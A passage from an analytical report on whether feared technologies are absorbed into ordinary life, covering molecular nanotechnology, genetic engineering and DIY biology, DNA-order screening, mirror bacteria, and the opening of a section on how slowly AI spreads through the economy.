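where ΔE is the extra energy the wrong reaction needs, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT is about 0.0257 electronvolts. To limit mistakes to one in a trillion, ΔE must be at least 0.0257 × ln(10¹²), or 0.71 electronvolts, which is about a fifth of the energy that breaks an ordinary bond between two carbon atoms. Physics doesn't forbid a gap of that size, but a designer would have to find one for every step of the construction.

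Smalley believed the list of suitable reactions was very short, but offered no calculation to support this. Drexler cited the calculations in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), but had no experiment to cite. He sketched a route in stages, in which self-assembled machines working in liquid would help build more precise ones, but he gave no design for the first machine. Smalley concluded that Drexler implicitly agreed the idea could not work, which doesn't follow from Drexler's failure to provide a plan.

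Both men also worried about public opinion. Drexler thought false reassurance would cause a backlash, and that a country that neglected molecular manufacturing would in effect disarm itself. Smalley had just read thirty essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he accused Drexler of frightening children.

Drexler's supporters thought he had won. The Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, emphasised Smalley's admission that assemblers could do precise chemistry with something like enzymes. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, wrote that no critic had sustained a scientific case against him. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s the technology would help to overcome poverty and disease. In 2006, however, a committee of the US National Research Council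 found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such manufacturing, and it recommended experiments.

### Coatings, chips and vaccines

Most nanotechnology products that arrived were improvements to older ones. Manufacturers used tiny particles of zinc oxide to make sunscreen transparent, and added carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon) to plastics and battery electrodes. In 2023 the American government was paying small firms to develop anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, paper water filters containing silver, and composite tanks for liquid hydrogen.

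Computer chips went further. In 1986 Drexler wrote that each transistor contained trillions of atoms. The densest chips of 2025 had roughly 300 million transistors per square millimetre, so each transistor took up about 3,300 square nanometres. A piece of silicon with that area and a depth of 50 nanometres contains about 8 million atoms. Chipmakers achieved this by improving what Drexler called bulk technology, using light and chemicals to print patterns on silicon. Sales of each generation of chips paid for the next.

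The most dramatic product was the lipid nanoparticle, the tiny ball of fat that carries the active ingredient of a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine. The mRNA is a strand of instructions for making a protein. It breaks down quickly in the body, and its negative charge keeps it from passing through cell membranes. To protect it, manufacturers dissolve four kinds of fatty molecule in alcohol and mix them rapidly with mRNA in acidic water. The acid gives one of these fats a positive charge, so it sticks to the mRNA, and the mixture assembles itself into particles about 100 nanometres across.

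After the injection, a cell takes the particle into a small sac. The sac becomes acidic, the fat regains its positive charge and disrupts the sac's membrane, and a little of the mRNA escapes. The cell's ribosomes read the mRNA and make one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system learns to recognise.

American and European regulators first approved a drug that used lipid nanoparticles in 2018, for a rare nerve disease. The first Covid-19 vaccines to use them followed in December 2020, and people received billions of doses. These vaccines came close to Drexler's idea of giving instructions to a molecular machine, but they worked in water and with the ribosomes of a living cell, as Smalley had said such machinery must.

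### The National Nanotechnology Initiative

The American government has paid for much of this research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001. Its goals are to keep the United States ahead in research, turn results into products, maintain laboratories, train workers and develop the technology responsibly. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives these figures, in millions of dollars.

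| Purpose | 2024, actual | 2025, estimate | 2026, president's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 1,060 | 985 | 717 |
| Applications and devices | 857 | 814 | 496 |
| Laboratories and instruments | 251 | 250 | 212 |
| Education and training | 27 | 25 | 9 |
| Responsible development | 54 | 49 | 16 |
| Total | 2,248 | 2,122 | 1,449 |

The president asked for a cut of about a third, although Congress decides the actual amount. The request would still raise the budget for military research to $394 million, more than double the 2016 figure.

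The programme has cost nearly $47 billion including the 2026 request, more than the Manhattan Project even after adjusting for inflation. But the Manhattan Project had one product to make, while the nanotechnology money went to many separate projects through some twenty departments and agencies. Drexler warned in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects would never produce molecular manufacturing. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers believed they were investing in his version of nanotechnology. Most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists who used the same word for their own work.

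### Testing whether nanotechnology is general-purpose

A government might reasonably spend this much on a general-purpose technology, which spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Youtie, Iacopetta and Graham (2007), in *Assessing the nature of nanotechnology*, looked for signs of this in patents. Each patent lists the earlier patents it builds on, so an invention with many uses should receive citations from many fields. Their measure, the generality index, is

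G = 1 − Σ s²

where s is the share of a patent's citations that comes from one class of technology, and the sum covers all the classes. If every citation comes from one class, G is 0. If five classes provide a fifth each, G is 1 − 5 × 0.04, or 0.8.

Under the American patent classes, nanotechnology patents issued in 1990 scored an average of 0.62, compared with 0.61 for computers and 0.39 for drugs. Under the international classes, nanotechnology's lead over computers was much larger, at 0.64 to 0.44. Computers scored slightly higher than nanotechnology under the American classes in 1992 and 1993, according to a table by Youtie and colleagues, although their text says nanotechnology scored higher in every comparison.

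*Nanotechnology and the Emergence of a General Purpose Technology* (Graham and Iacopetta, 2008) repeated the test with more patents and three definitions of nanotechnology. The table gives the average generality for the combined sample. Scores for the late 1990s are lower partly because those patents had less time to receive citations.

| Patents issued | All | Information technology | Software only | Nanotechnology |
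|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| 1991–1995 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 1996–2000 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Nanotechnology's uses were therefore about as varied as those of computing, but the index ignores how many citations a patent receives. To measure how heavily each field used nanotechnology, Graham and Iacopetta calculated the share of its new patents that cited at least one nanotechnology patent. Even in the top 2% of fields, this share was only about 7% to 9%. The equivalent shares were 20% to 25% for combustion engines and 50% to 80% for information technology.

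More fundamentally, the generality index is not a reliable guide to economic importance. Youtie and colleagues noted that it may favour technologies based on science, since electricity patents from the 1920s scored lower than chemical and mechanical ones in an earlier study.

In *Nanotechnology as General Purpose Technology*, Kreuchauff and Teichert (2014), two researchers in Germany, found a gap between laboratories and companies. Nanotechnology made up about 6.5% of the scientific papers from 25 leading research institutions, about twice the share of information technology. Among the patents of 25 companies that spent heavily on research, it was still well behind combustion engines, at about 7%. They concluded that nanotechnology could become a general-purpose technology but was less clearly one than computing.

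Steel may be a better comparison than computers, as Graham and Iacopetta suggested, because it was a new material that improved thousands of other products. Steel output in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium grew about 256-fold between 1861 and 1913, but there is no comparable figure for nanotechnology because it covers so many unrelated materials. Outside computer chips, nanotechnology has had no obvious effect on productivity.

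### Old laws for new particles

Governments mostly regulated nanomaterials under existing laws. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that smaller particles of a listed chemical did not count as a new chemical, because the molecules were the same. Carbon nanotubes could count as new, because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite or diamond. A company therefore had to notify the agency before making a new kind of nanotube, but not before making ultrafine titanium dioxide. In 2017 the agency began requiring one-time reports on nanoscale versions of existing chemicals.

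The European Union amended its laws one at a time to cover nanomaterials. Since 2013 cosmetics companies have had to put the word "nano" beside any nanomaterial listed on the label. Since 2020 chemical companies have had to give safety information on each nanoscale form of a substance they register. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring, after its food safety authority said it could not rule out damage to DNA. Some of the colouring's particles are nanoscale, but food companies had used it for decades before anyone called it nanotechnology.

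Workplace rules have been weaker. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found inflammation like that caused by asbestos. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended a limit of one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air, but employers are not legally required to meet it. The institute spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024, and the president requested no money for this work in the 2026 budget.

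This counts as absorption in this report's sense, because existing laws adjusted while the materials spread. Whether the laws adjusted in time is less certain. No large outbreak of disease has followed, but asbestos can take several decades to cause cancer, and few people worked with nanotubes before 2000, so any similar harm from nanotubes might not have appeared yet.

### Sterling's forecast

In 2011 Sterling treated tiny robots and grey goo as melodrama. He thought the word "nanotechnology" would probably fall out of use because of hype, and that the technology would likely produce pollutants, home microlabs and new composite materials. He also expected chips to keep shrinking.

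He was right about composites and chips but wrong about the word "nanotechnology", at least in government, which still used it for more than $2 billion of annual spending in 2025. Advertisers use it less, and most people who had an mRNA vaccine probably never thought of it as nanotechnology. The home microlab arrived in a modest form during the pandemic, when millions of people tested themselves for Covid-19 with paper strips, many of which used gold nanoparticles to make the coloured line.

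Sterling's forecast of pollutants was partly right. Scientists and regulators do worry about tiny particles, but much of their concern is about fragments of ordinary plastic, which come from a much older industry. He did not mention vaccines, but he sensibly advised anyone who wanted a very small engine to adapt the machinery of cells.

### Absorbed, or never built?

Nanotechnology is a weaker example of a frightening technology becoming ordinary than it looks, because the coatings and vaccines that became ordinary are different from the assemblers that frightened people. If nobody has built an assembler, assemblers will cause no upheaval whether institutions cope with upheaval well or badly, so the lack of upheaval is not evidence of either. Anyone who uses nanotechnology as reassurance about AI has to argue that AI will also fall short of the forecasts, which is a claim about engineering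 rather than about how well societies adjust.

The history gives a reason to distrust forecasts that rely only on what physics allows. What it implies about absorption depends on why nobody has built an assembler. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, nobody ever will, and the case is not evidence about absorption. If the main obstacle was money, people who expect absorption have a better argument. Nobody would buy a half-finished assembler, whereas chipmakers could sell each improvement. A technology that has to pay for itself at each stage gives people time to notice it and respond. But a government can pay for the unprofitable stages, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

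Researchers can now do some of what Drexler described, but only with amounts of material far smaller than a gram. In 1989 physicists at IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name. In 2003 a Japanese team removed and replaced single silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. In 2025 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies described a microscope in which molecules standing on a surface pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a probe. That December, an Australian company reported a quantum processor with eleven qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer), made by placing phosphorus atoms precisely in silicon.

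Self-assembly has produced much larger quantities. The 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the developers of metal-organic frameworks. These are crystals full of tiny holes, and they form when metal ions and organic molecules join in a regular pattern. Chemists have made more than 100,000 kinds, according to the National Science and Technology Council, and by April 2026 companies were selling some of them to capture carbon dioxide or collect water from air. The crystals' structure is precise to the atom, but a chemist can't choose the position of each atom, as an assembler would.

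Protein design, where Drexler expected engineers to start, has made the most progress. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how a long chain of amino acids would fold, but Drexler argued that designing new proteins to fold predictably might be easier. In 2003, ten days before Drexler's exchange with Smalley appeared, a team that included the biochemist David Baker reported designing a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. In 2025 Baker's group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carried out a multi-step reaction, though less efficiently than the best natural enzymes.

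These enzymes work in water, so they do not settle the argument with Smalley, who accepted that enzymes could do precise chemistry. But they show that engineers have taken Drexler's first step, almost forty years after he proposed it. If the later steps are possible, molecular manufacturing is late and its effects on society are still to come. If they are not, the designed proteins will remain part of biotechnology and probably reach the public as medicines and industrial enzymes. In 2022, South Korea approved a Covid-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle.

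## What became of biohacking and synthetic biology

Genetic engineering is a better test of absorption than nanotechnology because industry went on to use the same technique that frightened people in the 1970s. Scientists had learned to join DNA from different organisms into one molecule, called recombinant DNA, and put it into bacteria. The bacteria copy the new gene whenever they divide and may also make the protein it encodes.

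### From Asilomar to insulin

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes what followed. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the work. Mertz gave it up. Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria. Their success suggested that bacteria could make human hormones and that dangerous genes could cross between species.

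In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone experiments that gave bacteria a resistance to antibiotics that they did not already have, or that linked the genes of animal viruses to bacterial DNA. About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to start again. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they agreed that researchers should design containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not live in the human gut. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, but private companies did not have to follow them.

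Asilomar dealt almost entirely with accidents. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the meeting would not discuss the engineering of human beings or the military use of the technique. A month later the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning germ weapons, came into force, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was secretly expanding its weapons programme.

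Commercial interest began before the safety rules did. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, while the pause both men had signed was still in effect, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines that followed required a maximum-containment laboratory for copying a natural human gene, because nobody knew what else the DNA might carry. Genentech therefore hired chemists to build an insulin gene from scratch, which the guidelines did not restrict. A rival group at the University of California used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and eventually destroyed the resulting bacteria. Genentech's bacteria made human insulin in 1978, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines later that year.

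The drug company Eli Lilly had a practical reason to want the new insulin, because it was extracting the hormone from slaughtered pigs and cattle. Genentech says that one pound took 8,000 pounds of glands from 23,500 animals. Lilly applied for approval on 14 May 1982, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it on 28 October. Junod (2007), the agency's historian, records that Lilly made the two halves of the insulin molecule in separate vats, so that no escaped bacterium could produce working insulin in a person's gut. In one trial, doctors switched 121 of 243 patients from animal insulin to the new kind, and three months later their average dose had not changed.

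A former FDA reviewer, writing for the Cato Institute, notes that approval took five months when the average was 30.5, and credits the decision to treat gene splicing as an extension of familiar methods. Junod puts more weight on the FDA's caution in requiring a full application for a molecule identical to one that people already make. Both accounts are consistent with the agency applying its existing drug law as strictly as it could. Three years later, young people who had taken growth hormone from human corpses were dying of a rare brain disease, so the FDA had the hormone withdrawn and approved a safer, engineered version.

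Recombinant DNA was absorbed into ordinary economic life, and its products reached pharmacies eleven years after Pollack raised the alarm. Two things made this easier. One agency paid for most of the research, which gave researchers a strong reason to follow its guidelines, and the danger seems to have been small. No known outbreak has come from the kind of experiment that worried Pollack. Asilomar shows that scientists can pause their work and agree on rules, but not how well those rules would have worked if the technique had been truly dangerous.

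### Biology in garages and shared laboratories

By the 2000s some engineers wanted to make biology as easy to use as electronics. They called their field synthetic biology, and from 2004 they taught it to students through iGEM, a competition in which teams design organisms from standard pieces of DNA. iGEM grew from five teams to more than 300 a year by the late 2010s. People close to the field also took the idea outside universities. *The Global "DIYbio" Community* (Kuiken, 2020) dates the first American meeting of do-it-yourself biologists to May 2008 and the first community laboratories to December 2010. Like gym members, members of a community laboratory pay a monthly fee and share the equipment.

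The press expected biohacking to turn out worse than it did. In 2012 *The Atlantic* published a scenario in which an anonymous biohacker designs a virus in 2016 to kill the American president. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, therefore surveyed do-it-yourself biologists. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet 2013) reports 359 replies, received between January and March 2013, 82% of them from the United States. Only 8% of respondents worked exclusively at home. In the previous two years, 45% had added a gene to bacteria and 13% had synthesised one. About 6% had worked with material that needed more than the lowest level of safety precautions, mostly human cells. Three-quarters opposed new government oversight at the time, but 43% thought it would be needed later.

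The survey is good evidence that the typical hobbyist was harmless, but it could easily have missed the rare exception, because answering was voluntary and anyone with something to hide had good reason not to. It also included many professionals, with about 28% of respondents doing at least part of their work in an academic, corporate or government laboratory.

A later survey, reported in *Extra-institutional science* (Eireiner, 2025), found much the same kind of people. Of the 152 people who replied in 2021, 92% had some college education, 76% had a natural science degree or were studying for one, and more than half had worked in academia or still did. Most do-it-yourself biologists were trained biologists working without an employer's laboratory.

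Do-it-yourself biology has not grown as its founders hoped. For *Make your own laboratory* (2025), Eireiner interviewed 23 do-it-yourself biologists in Britain, Germany and Canada. One called 2016 and 2017 the height of the British "craze". Several laboratories have closed since, and by 2022 only two community laboratories in Britain had registered to work with genetically modified organisms. Others had become what members call zombie spaces, which look active online but where nobody answers messages. The pandemic drove away members and their fees, and rents rose.

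Some biohackers experiment on themselves. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, first described in 2012, uses a short strand of RNA to guide an enzyme that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Josiah Zayner, a former NASA researcher, sold kits for editing bacteria with CRISPR and in 2017 injected himself with DNA intended to make his muscles grow. The injection had no visible effect, and he later said he regretted setting the example. The FDA warned that selling gene therapy kits for self-treatment was illegal, and California passed a law requiring a warning label on such kits. Most community laboratories kept away from self-experimentation. The code of conduct at BioCurious in California, quoted in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation*, forbids members to inject substances.

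### Reading DNA and writing it

The cost of sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical letters in DNA, has fallen faster than that of almost any other technology in history. The National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost at the centres it funded, and DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces its figures. A human genome cost about $95 million to sequence in September 2001 and about $500 in May 2022, so the cost halved about every 14 months. If it had halved every two years, the usual pace for computer chips, a genome would still have cost about $73,000 in 2022. Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing* puts the cost at about $200 on machines that the American company Illumina sold in 2024.

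Writing DNA has not followed the same path. The Chinese-American company GenScript reported an average price of 34 cents per base pair (one rung of the DNA ladder) for the genes it made in 2014, according to *On DNA and Transistors*, a post by the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson. Carlson suspected that GenScript had counted both strands, which would make the usual price about 17 cents. *Emerging biotech atlas part two*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, more recently gave a range of 10 to 30 euro cents. At those prices a gene of 1,000 letters costs €100 to €300, which a hobbyist can afford. The letters of a whole human genome would cost between €320 million and €960 million, before the pieces were joined together.

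Sequencing is also much faster than synthesis. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) describes a sequencing machine that can read over 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of a person's time to start each run. Carlson could find no new commercial synthesis instrument with published performance figures since 2008. Short strands of DNA made on chips are far cheaper, at a tenth of a cent per letter or less, but somebody still has to assemble them into genes and check for errors.

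### Why cheap DNA did not bring quick results

Even free DNA would not have made biology easy. If DNA makes up 5% of a project's cost, free DNA can save at most 5%. The rest goes on salaries, equipment, failed experiments and, for a medicine, years of trials. Biologists can read a genome without knowing what each gene does, and even when they know, they may not be able to predict how a cell will react to it.

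Much of the difficulty is in the handwork, which depends on tacit knowledge that people cannot fully write down, such as how a healthy culture looks or how roughly one can treat a tube of cells. Biologists usually learn it by working beside someone who already has it. One of Eireiner's interviewees called this nearly an apprenticeship, and said that community laboratories struggle to provide it because few trained people have free evenings.

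de Lange, Dunn and Peek (2022), in *Short on time and big on ideas*, interviewed 16 people from 11 community laboratories, about half of all those they could identify in the world. The laboratories were surprisingly well equipped, largely with machines that professional laboratories had donated. Members were short of time, and found it hard to coordinate work on living things that would not wait until everybody was free. Eireiner's British organisers put money first, but they were paying the rent, which nobody donates.

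de Lange and colleagues also drew a typical project as a chain of steps, each of which uses the product of the last. Any step can fail, and the biologist has few chances to check before the end. A little arithmetic shows how much skill matters in such a chain. If each step works independently with the same probability p, a project of n steps works with probability pⁿ.

| Chance that each step works | Chance that 10 steps all work | Chance that 20 steps all work |
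|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |

A beginner who gets each step right four times out of five will need about nine attempts, on average, to complete a ten-step project once. An expert who gets each step right 99% of the time will usually succeed on the first attempt. Cheaper DNA lowers the cost of each attempt but does not change these odds. Kits, robots and better instructions can improve them, so the need for tacit skill slows the spread of a technique but does not stop it permanently.

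The pandemic gave amateur biologists a strong reason to work quickly. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* followed volunteers who used an online platform to work on tests and other tools. The volunteers took safety seriously, but most of their projects never got far enough to raise significant safety problems.

Professionals had trouble too. In the 2000s the chemical engineer Jay Keasling and his colleagues engineered yeast to make an ingredient of the malaria drug artemisinin, which farmers otherwise extract from a shrub. The work took about 150 person-years. The French company Sanofi began commercial production in 2013, but by 2015 the farmed version was so cheap that Sanofi made none.

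### Products, bankruptcies and peptides

Investors learned the same lesson but lost more money. Zymergen, a California company that designed microbes to make industrial materials, raised about $500 million on the stock market in April 2021. Four months later it told shareholders to expect no product revenue that year. Amyris, which had worked on the malaria drug, went bankrupt in 2023.

In 2013, hobbyists raised nearly $500,000 from the public to make a plant that glows in the dark, but they never delivered it. Glowing plants once worried environmental groups, but in 2024 a company called Light Bio began selling a glowing petunia for $29, a typical garden centre price, after the US Department of Agriculture had cleared it. Professional biologists spent years developing the petunia, which uses genes from a mushroom.

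Gene editing reached patients through hospitals. In late 2023 British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. Its American list price was $2.2 million. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his mutation alone and made in about six months. The CRISPR cutting tool is cheap enough for schools to buy, but a safe treatment still needs specialists, testing and a hospital.

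Self-treatment became a much bigger business through peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject in the hope of healing injuries, sleeping better or ageing more slowly. Some peptides are well-tested drugs. Semaglutide, the weight-loss drug sold as Wegovy, is a modified peptide that passed large clinical trials, and its manufacturer makes the basic chain in engineered yeast. Others have hardly been tested in humans, and sellers often label them "for research use only" even though people buy them to inject.

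In July 2026 the FDA asked an outside committee whether compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, should be allowed to supply seven untested peptides. FDA scientists had advised against all seven. But the committee voted 8 to 6, with one abstention, for BPC-157 to treat a bowel disease and for KPV to treat wounds and inflammation, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026). By the end of the second day it had backed six of the seven. Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called the result highly unusual and noted that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted easier access to peptides.

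The advisers' vote did not bind the FDA (ABC News, *FDA advisers narrowly vote to add 6 peptides*, 2026). In November, the consumer newsletter article *The FDA and the Unproven Peptide BPC-157* (2026) still treated the agency's decision as pending. It found no evidence that BPC-157 is safe or effective and told readers not to take it even if the FDA allowed pharmacies to supply it.

Insulin and peptides both came in through markets and existing law, but the law adjusted to them in opposite ways. Lilly had to produce evidence before it could sell insulin. With peptides, so many people started injecting first that regulators came under pressure to permit it. A legal supply might well be purer than a grey-market one, which is a reason to permit peptides, but permitting them would not show that they work.

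### Sterling's yogurt and the edited babies

In 2011 Sterling classed "super babies" as melodrama in genetics. He thought anyone who made one would be crazy, because next year's model would be better. He said the likely breakthrough would be in bacteria, since tinkering with them causes little political trouble. He imagined a yogurt full of engineered microbes that would do inside the body what altered genes might have done, and joked that termite bacteria could help people live on straw. He also expected life-extending drugs to come "creeping in under the door", as Viagra had.

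He was broadly right about food and drugs. Most American cheesemakers already used an enzyme from engineered microbes, which the FDA had approved in 1990. Since 2019 a company in California has sold a drink containing engineered bacteria that are supposed to break down a by-product of alcohol. By late 2025 about one American adult in eight was taking semaglutide or a similar drug, and few of them would have called it biohacking. His example of the coming industry was less successful. He pointed to the biologist Craig Venter, whose company had a large contract with Exxon to develop fuel from algae, but Exxon had given up on algae by 2023.

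In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which HIV uses to enter cells. The changes did not match the natural mutation known to protect people, and some of the girls' cells may not have been edited. A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

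Scientists had tried to prevent this with the method that had worked in the 1970s. The 2017 paper *Trust in Science* compares the two cases. In both, biologists talked informally, published a letter calling for a ban on certain uses, and then held a conference. But Baltimore had kept human engineering, among other subjects, off the agenda at Asilomar. By 2018 the tools were cheap, no single agency controlled the funding, and a small team with access to a fertility clinic could do the work.

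Sterling's argument about next year's model assumed a seller who needed repeat customers, but He Jiankui was looking for a scientific first. China has since made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials of the procedure, although by late 2025 at least two American start-ups had raised money to study embryo editing. Other companies already sell DNA tests that rank a couple's embryos by predicted health and even intelligence. Those tests fit Sterling's everyday category well, but the three edited children do not, because changing the law afterwards cannot undo their edits, which they may pass on to their children.

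### Mirror bacteria

Learning from experience would not help with a mirror bacterium, whose first escape could be a catastrophe. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, while a mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

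In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Immune systems and natural predators recognise other organisms largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to control a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. Several of them had wanted to create mirror cells themselves but had changed their minds.

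The prediction is uncertain, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to study, and some biologists think one would struggle to find food it could digest. The case for stopping is still strong because little would be lost. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell, and the group did not ask chemists to stop. Scientists gave up a few research projects, but it would be much harder to stop a technology that already had customers.

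### Checking orders for DNA

The Asilomar conference also left out deliberate harm. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer, a virologist in New York, announced that his team had made poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. Companies that make DNA responded by screening orders. Software compares each sequence with a list of dangerous ones, and staff check who the customer is. Since 2009 many of the largest companies have belonged to a consortium whose members promise to do this.

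The promise is voluntary, and a company that breaks it can sell for less. Checking an order costs roughly the same whatever the DNA costs, so it becomes a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. Checking also doesn't always work. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed test orders for parts of a dangerous virus, and 36 of 38 companies supplied them. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins that screening software missed. The software's makers fixed most of the weakness before the team published. Synthesisers that fit on a laboratory bench create another gap, because their owners do not have to order DNA from anyone.

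In 2024 the Biden administration told scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the end of 2025 no US federal law required companies to screen orders, and in early 2026 two senators introduced a bill that would. Britain has guidance on screening but no legal duty. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a law that the European Parliament and the member states must approve.

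Screening only some DNA orders gives less protection than the share screened would suggest. Ordinary customers gain nothing by avoiding screening, but someone with bad intentions can look for a company that does not screen, and one such person could do harm even if no wider market for the technology developed.

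## What slows AI on its way into the economy, and what the data show

A company can offer a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is finished, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known case that AI will be absorbed into ordinary economic life. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to come slowly enough for people to influence them, though they also expect it to change work as thoroughly as the Industrial Revolution did.

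### Four stages and what slows each one

The table follows Narayanan's slides, which give each stage its own measure and its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Scores on standard tests | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Trials of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of a working product |
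| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Services tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and habits |

Test scores can make a method look more useful than it is. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan also thinks models have learned most of what they can from the internet and now have to learn by doing. In *Lab vs. Life*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman compares the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any person after playing against itself for about three hours. Waymo's cars had been in development for about twenty years when Newman wrote in 2025, but they still did not carry passengers on motorways or in snow, because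 engineers had to find the problems on real roads.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan say that testing in the real world causes two delays. Developers have to wait for failures to happen, and customers don't want to be the ones affected. An AI travel agent that booked the right flight 95% of the time would do well in a demonstration but fail one customer in twenty.

Early users then find problems that the developers missed. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. People also take time to learn what a product can do. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day, according to the newsletter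 AI as Normal Technology.

Adaptation is slower still because many people have to change together. American air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known. Factory owners took decades to rebuild their factories around electric motors. Even after everyone has adapted, faster tools may not help society much in some work, such as litigation, where lawyers on both sides could write twice as many pages and leave the judge with twice as much to read.

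Slow adoption also slows invention, because developers need experience from users to improve their methods. This part of the argument matters most to whether AI could bring a sharp break, because if it is right, a laboratory could not produce a greatly superior system without the outside world. It is weakest for skills that a computer can practise and check alone, as AlphaZero did with chess. Programming is partly like this, since a computer can run a program and check whether it passes a test.

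Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "deployment is not diffusion" for the difference between having access to AI and making much use of it. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saved a quarter of that time, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. Doctors show the same pattern. Most told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but this included transcribing their notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

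Another of their examples has held up less well against later data. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed this as a rush of curious people because the number had only doubled a year later. But OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025, so growth had picked up again, although user counts don't measure what people did with ChatGPT.

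In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor base their labour-market argument on slow diffusion and their argument about safety from misuse on society's defences, so a reader can accept one without the other.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Programming is the best place to test the theory, because AI is very good at it, programmers adopted it quickly, and few regulations limit its use. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into three layers. Engineers decide what to build, design and write the program, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and answering for its faults. AI has greatly reduced the work in the second layer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the first and third, because both require a deep understanding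 of the program and the business it serves.

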